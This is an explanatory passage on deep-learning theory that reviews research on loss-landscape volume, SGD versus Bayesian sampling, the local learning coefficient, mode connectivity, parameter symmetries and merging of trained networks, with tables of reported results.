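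The result also depends on how we measure volume. Dinh and colleagues proved that the ordinary volume around a ReLU network's minimum is infinite, so researchers usually weight each parameter setting by the probability that random initialisation would produce it. In the two-parameter model with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the low-loss strip is about 7 times narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1). If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution, the strip near (10, 0.1) also gets about 10^21 times less weight because it is further from the origin.

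A region's volume differs from the size of the set of starting points that lead to it. Suppose a single parameter starts at random between 0 and 10, and a ridge at 2 separates two valleys. The low-loss stretch is 1.5 long in the left valley and 0.5 long in the right one. A low-loss setting chosen at random is in the left valley 75% of the time, but gradient descent ends there only if it starts below 2, which happens 20% of the time. The left-to-right volume ratio is 3, but the odds of ending in the left valley are 1/4. The density ratio, which compares the probability of ending in each valley per unit of its low-loss volume, is 1/12.

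Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that if some solutions have volumes many orders of magnitude larger than others, larger sets of starting points should lead to them. This argument is plausible but not a proof.

### Finding networks by guessing

One way to test the hypothesis is to remove the optimiser. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this with guess and check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. If these networks do as well on new data as networks trained with SGD, generalisation doesn't depend on a bias in SGD towards good solutions.

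Chiang and colleagues tested LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2 to 32 training examples. Bad solutions exist, since the network can fit every training example and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet networks found by random guessing did about as well as those trained by SGD when their losses were similar, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. They note that without this matching SGD would do much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

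Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the choice of starting weights had also held SGD back. They used 16 images of zeros and sevens and collected 2,000 networks with each method:

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

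The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a whole layer of this ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change its classifications. But it strongly affects SGD, because large starting weights give large outputs, which make the loss and its gradient tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then practically stops, even if some images are barely on the right side of the boundary.

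Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. These already fitted the training images, but further training nearly always improved their accuracy on new ones. On this task, the best networks therefore fill only a small part of the space of fitting networks, and SGD is biased towards them. But the guessed networks' accuracy of 82.8% is still far above the 50% expected from random labels, so the architecture provides much of the generalisation by itself.

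Changing the network's size helped to separate the two effects. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width hardly changed the accuracy of random solutions. In deeper networks, random solutions did worse, and SGD's did worse or no better. In these tests, the benefit of width came from SGD and the harm from depth came from the architecture. Deeper networks can still generalise very well with much more data.

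Guessing is hard to scale because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. If a random network's labels were like coin tosses, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. With ten classes, fitting 32 examples would take about 10^32 guesses.

### Does the amount of data matter?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to reach 600 examples and ten classes. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at each step instead of guessing a whole new network. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers the walk away from the common combinations. Once the walk visits all the combinations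 about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination.

They used 30, 300 and 600 training images of digits or clothing. SGD's advantage over a randomly chosen network that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalised as well as SGD's or better. However, 600 images is a small dataset, and networks with only two values per weight may behave differently from ordinary ones.

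There is also a theoretical reason to expect random solutions to do well when there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples with weights up to a certain size. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also produce the correct outputs, the random network's error rate on new examples is very likely to be at most about

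wdWD/n,

up to constants and logarithms. An error here means missing the correct output by more than a chosen tolerance. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights.

The large network can imitate the small one by using only w units in each layer. These units must not depend on the others, which constrains about wW weights per layer, but most of the remaining weights can take almost any value. The weights that compute functions available to a small network therefore fill a very large volume. With 16 examples, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing and doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's results.

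### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 digits labelled as even or odd, far more data than guessing can handle. They approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, which gives the distribution of a network's outputs and becomes exact as the network's layers become infinitely wide. Conditioning this distribution on the training data gives an approximate Bayesian posterior, so they did not need to guess networks until some fit the data.

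Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times with SGD, and drew a million samples from the approximate Bayesian posterior. For each trained network and each sample, they recorded the labels given to the same 100 test images. About 10^30 lists of labels are possible, but the same few tens of lists made up 90% of the results under both methods. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling, and a given list's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

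This match is less striking than the number 10^30 makes it seem. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the images' individual error probabilities gave a good estimate of a whole list's probability. Much of the match may therefore arise only because both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The match is still good evidence that, on this task, most of the generalisation doesn't depend on SGD. A finer comparison would take far more computation, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

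The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was then 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for Bayesian sampling. Lists that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian results but only 24.3% of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels reduce the differences in volume, so other influences on the optimiser matter more.

Training settings still affected the error with clean labels. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Volume may explain why the error is near 2% rather than 50%, but getting the lower error still requires tuning the optimiser.

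### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around a single trained network. They chose random directions and measured the distance r that the parameters could move along each one before the network's outputs changed by more than a set amount. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. With a million parameters, a direction with a 1% larger r contributes 10^4,321 times as much to that average. A few rare directions therefore determine the average, and a random sample almost always misses them.

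The simple estimate is therefore usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Using Adam's records of gradient size to choose gentle directions more often gives a larger and more accurate estimate. That estimate is still best treated as a lower bound, and nobody knows how far below the true volume it is.

For Pythia, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that random initialisation would land in the region around the trained model is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The region includes only networks whose predictions are almost the same as the trained model's, so it leaves out others that may do equally well.

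Scherlis and Belrose then used a method from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to compare a normal network with a "poisoned" one, whose training also rewarded mistakes on a separate set of photographs. Both networks had 3.4 million parameters and learned the same CIFAR-10 training photographs. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although it had the larger one for much of the run. But the poisoned network had to meet an extra requirement, and such a requirement might shrink the volume even if it improved generalisation.

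### How more data changes the volumes

Fan and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled examples. They trained networks on different shares of a dataset and then measured the volumes using only the loss on a small subset, such as 60 of the 60,000 digits. Every network fitted the subset, but those that had trained on more data filled less space around their solutions. These are the accuracies on new images for two kinds of network:

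| Task | Trained on 0.1% of the data | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 23.0% | 75.5% |

The small dataset's loss surface therefore contains much better solutions, but they are narrow, and training on that dataset doesn't find them. This supports the volume hypothesis and contradicts the claim that the flattest solutions generalise best. It also weakens the evidence from poisoned networks, since networks that generalise very well can have small volumes too.

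As Fan and colleagues added data, the low-loss region around almost every solution shrank. In the image tasks, the solutions from small datasets soon stopped counting as solutions because the new examples raised their loss above the threshold. The narrower solutions from larger datasets were then the widest ones left. For the fully connected digit network, the greatest distance the parameters could move fell roughly as (number of examples)^(−0.18), so a thousand times as much data cut it to about 29%. Adding wrongly labelled examples gave smaller regions than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most narrow solutions are bad.

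The pattern did not always hold in modular arithmetic or in a task with points arranged in a spiral, where training sometimes found a smaller region than the one around a network trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind may together have a larger volume. Their method measures one region at a time, so it can't test this. Unless someone can estimate how many such regions there are, the volume hypothesis is consistent with training finding either the larger or the smaller region.

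On a fixed dataset, sharpness-aware minimisation found solutions with larger volumes and modestly better accuracy, so looking for wider solutions can help. But training on more data improved accuracy much more, and it did so by finding solutions that had been narrow on the smaller dataset.

### The local learning coefficient

These estimates measure volume at one chosen threshold. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, instead describes how the volume grows as the allowed loss rises. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

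V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With one parameter, the volume is the width of the low-loss interval:

| Allowed loss c | Width for x² | Width for x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The region where the loss is at most c has width 2c^(1/2) for x² and 2c^(1/4) for x⁴, so λ, the exponent of c, is ½ and ¼. A smaller λ means more space remains as the allowed loss approaches zero. If all N curvatures are positive, λ is N/2, while completely flat directions add nothing to it. One can therefore think of 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

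In the two-parameter model, λ is ½ at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so this kind of rescaling doesn't change λ. But λ leaves out the constant factor in the volume, so it doesn't determine the volume at a practical threshold. For 1,000,000x⁴, λ is still ¼, but the width at c = 0.01 is only 0.02, a tenth of the width for x².

In Bayesian learning, the coefficient helps determine which solution wins. With n training examples, most of the posterior within a region lies where the average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The region's share is therefore roughly proportional to

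e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is its lowest average loss. If two regions fit equally well but their coefficients differ by 10, the one with the smaller coefficient is favoured by a factor of about 10^40 when n is 10,000. If the other region's loss is lower by 0.001, it overtakes at about 117,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes this preference as internal model selection, in which simpler means having a smaller λ.

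*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected generalisation error of Bayesian learning as λ/n. In this setting, λ also determines which of several equally good fits is more likely. The result assumes, among other things, that the model can represent the true source of the data.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

SGD doesn't generally sample from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), it would behave like a Bayesian sampler if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. Real gradient noise meets neither condition, and ordinary training runs end long before reaching equilibrium. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore describes the theory's connection to SGD as a conjecture, although experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small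 models.

Researchers can still estimate λ for a network that SGD has trained. They add noise to gradient descent and let the parameters move around near the trained solution, while a penalty pulls them back toward it. At a low temperature T, the average rise in loss is about λT, which is T/2 for a loss of x² and T/4 for x⁴. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this a local Bayesian model. The model describes the shape of the loss surface near the solution, but doesn't show that SGD reached the solution because of that shape.

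*From Global to Local* (2025) reports that changes in the estimated coefficient during training correspond to changes in the network's behaviour. However, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler that produces such estimates to keep it numerically stable, and used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments.

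Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a reason why noisy training might move towards smaller values of the coefficient λ. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, it grows as y² near the x-axis, so λ is ½ there, and as x⁴ near the y-axis, where λ is ¼.

If the parameters start on the x-axis, noise keeps moving them slightly off it. The valley around the axis widens towards x = 0, and displacements to either side push the parameters in that direction, as in the earlier valley with changing curvature. In Larsson's units, the average push has strength 2/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The parameters should therefore reach the y-axis and stay there, moving from λ = ½ to λ = ¼ while the loss remains close to zero.

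Larsson finds the same tendency for a broad class of smooth losses in the limit of small learning rates, but doesn't prove that noisy gradient descent converges to the predicted motion. The analysis also assumes equal noise in every direction and excludes losses with corners, such as those of ReLU networks.

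## Are trained networks in separate basins?

Volume estimates measure the region around one network at a time, so they don't show whether two training runs end in separate regions or in different parts of the same one. If the two networks are in separate basins, the loss should rise between them, but whether it does depends on which paths between them we allow.

The barrier between networks A and B is the greatest rise in loss along the straight line between them, above the average of their losses:

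barrier = highest value of L((1 − α)A + αB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)), for α from 0 to 1.

Some researchers weight the average of the two losses by the position on the line, which changes nothing if the losses are equal. A and B have a straight-line connection if their barrier is close to zero. They have a curved connection if any continuous path joins them without a large rise in loss.

The two-parameter model, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows how the answers can differ:

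| Pair of minima | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the best curve |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) | 0.16 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie on the same branch of the hyperbola. The straight line between them leaves the hyperbola, but a path along the branch has zero loss throughout. The minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches. Any path between them, straight or curved, must cross w₁ = 0, where the loss is ½, so they are in separate basins.

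### Curves of low loss

In 2018, two groups independently found curved connections between networks that had trained from different random starts. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used paths with a single adjustable point C. In the simplest version, the path runs straight from A to C and then straight from C to B. They find C by training it:

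1. Keep A and B fixed, and start C at the midpoint between them.
2. Pick a random position on the path and build the network at that position.
3. Compute the gradient of that network's loss on a batch of examples.
4. Move C against this gradient, in proportion to C's share in the network at that position.
5. Repeat from step 2.

They also tried a smooth curve, (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B, where t runs from 0 to 1. These are the training losses, including a penalty on large weights:

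| Network and dataset | At the ends | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the bent path | Highest on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 158-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| 164-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.109 | 0.098 |

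The networks in the middle of the straight lines did no better than random guessing, which gives a loss of about 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with 100. On the curves, the loss hardly rose. A small language model gave a similar result. Its perplexity on new text (the exponential of the loss) was 83 at the ends, up to 682 on the line and at most 89 on the curve.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry. It places a chain of networks between A and B and moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slides along it towards the ends. Wherever the loss between two neighbours is too high, the method inserts another network.

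For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the paths averaged 0.0046, compared with 0.0008 at the ends. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.298, about seven times the 0.043 at the ends but far below the 4.6 of an untrained network. In wider and especially deeper networks, the loss along the paths was generally lower relative to that of an untrained network.

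If one of these searches finds a low-loss path, then such a path exists, unless the loss rises between the sampled points. A search that finds no such path doesn't rule one out, because a better search might find it.

The paths also connect networks that behave differently, not just rescaled copies of one network. In Draxler and colleagues' deep networks, the two ends of a path shared at most 70% of their mistakes on new images. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along a bent path and got an error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two ends. So the networks in between had learned something different from either end.

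When the path has one bend, the bend is a trained network, C, with a nearly straight-line connection to both A and B, although A and B have none to each other. Many networks can serve as C. When Garipov and colleagues ran the search twice for the same pair, the two bends were 29.6 apart, while A and B were 50 apart.

These results contradict the picture of isolated bowls, at least for networks of this size. But the loss is still high halfway along the straight line between A and B, so averaging their parameters would give a poor network even though a low-loss curve connects them. Garipov and colleagues instead used their finding to collect networks and average their predictions. Starting from one trained network, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate and saved a copy in each cycle. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, five extra passes over the data lowered the error by 0.56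 percentage points.

### One function in many places

A parameter symmetry is a change of the parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged, and it can create a barrier by itself. Take a network that computes x with two hidden ReLU units:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

A network can compute x with two hidden units, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other with incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes the sign of every weight, but the network still computes x. Averaging the weights of the two versions therefore sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

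At position α on the line between the two networks, the output is (1 − 2α)²x. If the training inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the barrier is ½, even though both networks compute the same function. So a high barrier is not evidence that two networks have learned different things.

A curved path also has to cross this ridge, because the first unit's incoming weight must pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point, the other unit would have to compute x alone, and a single relu unit can't do that for both positive and negative inputs.

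A spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero removes the obstacle. Draxler and colleagues explain this with another small problem, but the same moves work here:

1. Give the spare unit the incoming weight −1. Its output doesn't count yet, so nothing changes.
2. Gradually transfer the outgoing weight of −1 from the second unit to the spare one. Both compute relu(−x), so the total stays the same.
3. The second unit is now free. Change its incoming weight to 1, and transfer the first unit's outgoing weight to it.
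4. The first unit is now free. Change its incoming weight to −1, and transfer the spare unit's outgoing weight to it.

The two units have now swapped places, and the loss was zero throughout. This may partly explain why Draxler and colleagues found lower paths in larger networks, which have more spare units.

### Putting the units in the same order

The n hidden units in a layer can be put in n! different orders without changing the function the network computes. For 512 units, that is more than 10^1,166 orderings, and there is no reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same one.

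Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that these orderings, or permutations, account for the barriers. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) summarize the conjecture as the claim that, if two networks are wide enough, we can very probably reorder the units of one so that the barrier between them becomes small. On this view, training finds many copies of essentially one basin.

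Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a method called Git Re-Basin. Its simplest version, weight matching, searches for the ordering of B's units that brings B's weights closest to A's. If the neighbouring layers stay fixed, a computer can find the exact best ordering for one layer. But reordering a layer also rearranges the weights of the next one, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the orderings stop changing. It uses no data and doesn't compute the loss. In the network that computes x, it would pair each unit with its double, which would remove the barrier.

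The method removed the barrier between some image classifiers, but it needed very wide networks. Ito and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network had to be 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 four times.

The method also depended on how the networks normalise their signals. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), it worked at first only with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each example. Jordan and colleagues later extended it to networks with batch normalisation and to networks with no normalisation. Batch normalisation uses averages recorded over many examples, and the averages from A and B don't fit the network halfway between them, so one has to recompute them for that network.

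### Wide networks without reordering

The usual explanation for the need for width is that wider layers offer more orderings to choose from. Ito and colleagues cast doubt on this by widening networks and averaging them without any reordering. They compared the accuracy of the averaged network with that of the originals:

| Network and dataset | Width | Loss of accuracy without reordering | Loss of accuracy after weight matching |
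|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| 20-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Random reordering did little harm either, so in these networks width mattered more than order.

Two layers without an activation function are enough to show how this can happen. If A computes A₂A₁x and B computes B₂B₁x, the averaged network computes

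¼(A₂A₁ + B₂B₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁)x.

The last two terms pass one network's signals through the other network's second layer. If the layers are wide and each responds to only a few directions, the signals from B are almost perpendicular to the directions that A₂ responds to. These two terms are then nearly zero, and the output is half the average of the two networks' outputs. The averaged network predicts the same classes as an ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions, but with less confidence. Each further layer halves the output again.

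Ito and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In the widest networks, the outputs of the averaged network pointed in almost the same direction as the averaged outputs of the original networks. Weakening weight decay makes layers respond to more directions, and when Ito and colleagues did this, the effect disappeared.

The result is about accuracy more than the loss surface, because the loss barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues scaled the averaged network's outputs back up. The experiments also used small images and far wider networks than people normally train.

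### The extra symmetries of transformers

Reordering units isn't enough for transformers, which have more ways to change their parameters without changing their function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these symmetries into four classes, each of which includes the one before:

- **Permutations** reorder the hidden units in a layer.
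- **Semi-permutations** can also split a unit in two. For example, relu(z) equals relu(0.3z) + relu(0.7z). Attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text, allow both reordering and splitting.
- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The normalisation there depends only on the list's length, which rotation preserves, so the next layer can undo the rotation.
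- **Invertible transformations** apply inside an attention head. Its attention scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and cancel this in the other. Doubling one and halving the other is the simplest case.

Theus and colleagues first align the networks by weight matching and then train the alignment itself. At each step, they build a network near the midpoint of the line, compute its loss on a batch, and adjust the rotation and the orderings to lower that loss. A and B don't change their functions at any point. These are the barriers on test data for small vision transformers and a small version of GPT-2:

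| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotation removed the low barrier that otherwise remained, but the language model still had a barrier of 0.41, which raises its perplexity by about half.

In June 2026, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to public models. They trained transformations for both networks instead of one, and included the invertible matrices inside the attention heads. Most of their language models come from the Pythia family, in which one model of each size trained on a large text collection and another on the same collection with duplicates removed:

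| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Theus and colleagues' method | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

The Pythia barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18 at 6.9 billion parameters. But a barrier of 1.53 remained between two versions of OLMo-7B, another language model of about the same size, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

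Li and Shen describe the barrier at 160 million parameters as near zero, but small barriers can still noticeably hurt performance. A rise of 0.18 in the loss raises perplexity by about 20%. The large vision transformers had accuracies of 86% and 83%, and the worst network on the line between them had 69%.

### What a trained alignment shows

Trained alignment lowers the loss on the same line that the experiment then measures. The result is still valid as proof that a low-loss line exists. The transformations leave both networks' functions unchanged, so the loss surface contains a copy of A and a copy of B with a straight, low-loss line between them.

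A low loss barrier between networks A and B after alignment is weaker evidence that they learned the same thing in a different order. For the billion-parameter Pythia models, the rotation of the residual stream alone has about two million adjustable numbers, and the matrices inside the attention heads add more. With so many equivalent copies of each network to choose from, the search may find a pair with a low barrier even if the networks have less in common than the barrier suggests.

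Weight matching is a stricter test of a shared structure because it never uses the loss. In Theus and colleagues' small vision transformers, it removed most of the barrier by itself, and training then only refined the rotation, leaving the orderings of the units essentially unchanged. This is good evidence that the two networks' units correspond. In Li and Shen's larger models, however, weight matching removed almost none of the barrier.

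Li and Shen's language results also suggest that the alignment learned something about the test text. They trained it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. For the billion-parameter models, perplexity changed like this along the line:

| Position on the line | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
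| Perplexity | 17.7 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

The networks a tenth of the way along the path predict WikiText much better than either original. Training the alignment probably acted partly as fine-tuning on WikiText. It could improve the mixtures but not the originals, because the transformations preserve the originals' functions. From these low points, the loss rises by about 0.53 on the way to the middle, more than twice the reported barrier of 0.23.

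The merged model did worse than the original on other tasks, which supports this reading. The original billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on SciQ and 56.7% on ARC-Easy, two sets of science questions, while the merged model scored 64.4% and 37.2%. So a low barrier on one kind of text doesn't mean that the merged model keeps its other abilities. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more text might help.

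The size of the barrier also depends on how well the alignment was trained. Li and Shen prove that any line obtained by transforming both networks can also be obtained by transforming just one, up to a change that leaves every network's function the same. Transforming both still lowered the barrier, so it must have made the search easier. The remaining barriers are therefore upper limits, as with the searches for curves, and a better method might lower them.

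### Networks from different optimisers

Pairs of networks trained with the same optimiser might be easy to connect because the optimiser always leads them to similar solutions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, tested this with small GPT-2 models trained with AdamW or Muon. They aligned each pair as Theus and colleagues did, but also added a trained bend to the path between them.

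For pairs of models trained with the same optimiser, loss barriers along the straight line between the aligned models ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 across five text datasets. Along a bent path, the loss rose by only 0.01 to 0.06. A bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model was almost as low, with a loss between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points.

The networks changed steadily along that path. Muon spreads the strength of a weight matrix more evenly over its directions than AdamW does, and the stable rank, one measure of this evenness, rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. The low-loss region therefore contains networks that neither optimiser would normally produce.

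Whether solutions are connected also depends on the network's width. Zhang and colleagues prove that in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the perfect solutions that satisfy an optimiser's limits on the weights form a connected set. They also construct a problem for a network with two hidden units in which every path between the AdamW and Muon solutions, however curved, reaches a loss of at least ½.

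Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature to choose its steps, on four small networks that process handwritten digits. They searched for low-loss curves between solutions from the same optimiser. The quasi-Newton solutions tended to be further apart, with higher loss between them. But the quasi-Newton method also used the full training set at every step, so the difference could come from the lack of batch noise instead of the use of curvature.

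### Why related networks can be averaged

Averaging networks works much better when they share part of their training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies with different random batches. For all but the simplest image classifiers, copies made at the start ended up with a loss barrier on the straight line between them, while copies made after an early stretch of training did not.

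Symmetry is a partial explanation. Copies made after the units have taken on distinct roles inherit those roles in the same order, so their units don't need aligning afterwards. Copies made at the start also have their units in the same order, but the units haven't settled on roles yet, and different batches can push matching units towards different roles.

The quadratic approximation shows why averaging can then even improve on the originals. If A and B are a distance d apart and the loss along the line between them has constant curvature c, the loss at the midpoint is

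cd²/8

below the average of the losses at the ends. When c is positive, there is no barrier at all. In the valley picture, averaging partly cancels the networks' displacements from the floor, as it did between checkpoints of one run. If the displacements of n networks are independent, the average has only 1/n of their extra loss.

People average weights in two main ways. Stochastic weight averaging averages several points from a single training run, while Wortsman and colleagues' model soups average networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single network, whereas an ensemble has to run all its members.

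A small amount of mixing can help even when networks have no training in common. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 residual networks at 16 times the usual width on CIFAR-10 and aligned them in pairs by weight matching. Moving a tenth of the way towards the partner changed accuracy as follows:

| Direction of the move | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards the aligned partner | +0.18 points |
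| Towards the partner without alignment | −0.07 points |
| In a random direction | 0.00 points |

This is cleaner evidence than the dips in Li and Shen's perplexities, because weight matching doesn't use the loss. The direction of another trained network clearly matters. But when the mixed network corrected a mistake, its answer agreed with the partner's hardly more often than with an unrelated network's, so it didn't simply copy the partner.

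The gain in accuracy is too small to be a good reason for merging. In the same experiments, mixing the two networks' parameters raised accuracy from about 94.9% to 95.2%, while averaging their predictions raised it to 95.8%. For networks trained separately, an ensemble is still the safer choice if running both is practical.

### Fine-tuned networks that stay apart

Networks fine-tuned from the same model can also end up in separate basins, if two networks count as sharing a basin only when the loss stays low along the straight line between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined text classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained language model and found that they fell into clusters. The loss stayed low along lines between classifiers in the same cluster, but there were loss barriers between clusters.

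On specially written tests with unfamiliar sentences, networks in one cluster behaved as if they relied mainly on which words appeared, while those in another relied more on sentence structure. These barriers reflected a difference in what the networks had learned, unlike the barrier between the two versions of the network that computes x.

Averaging two networks trained from the same checkpoint is therefore worth trying, but the result needs testing. Measuring the loss at the midpoint between their weights takes little computation and reveals most failures. Testing the merged network on unfamiliar data can also reveal problems that a low loss on familiar data would hide.
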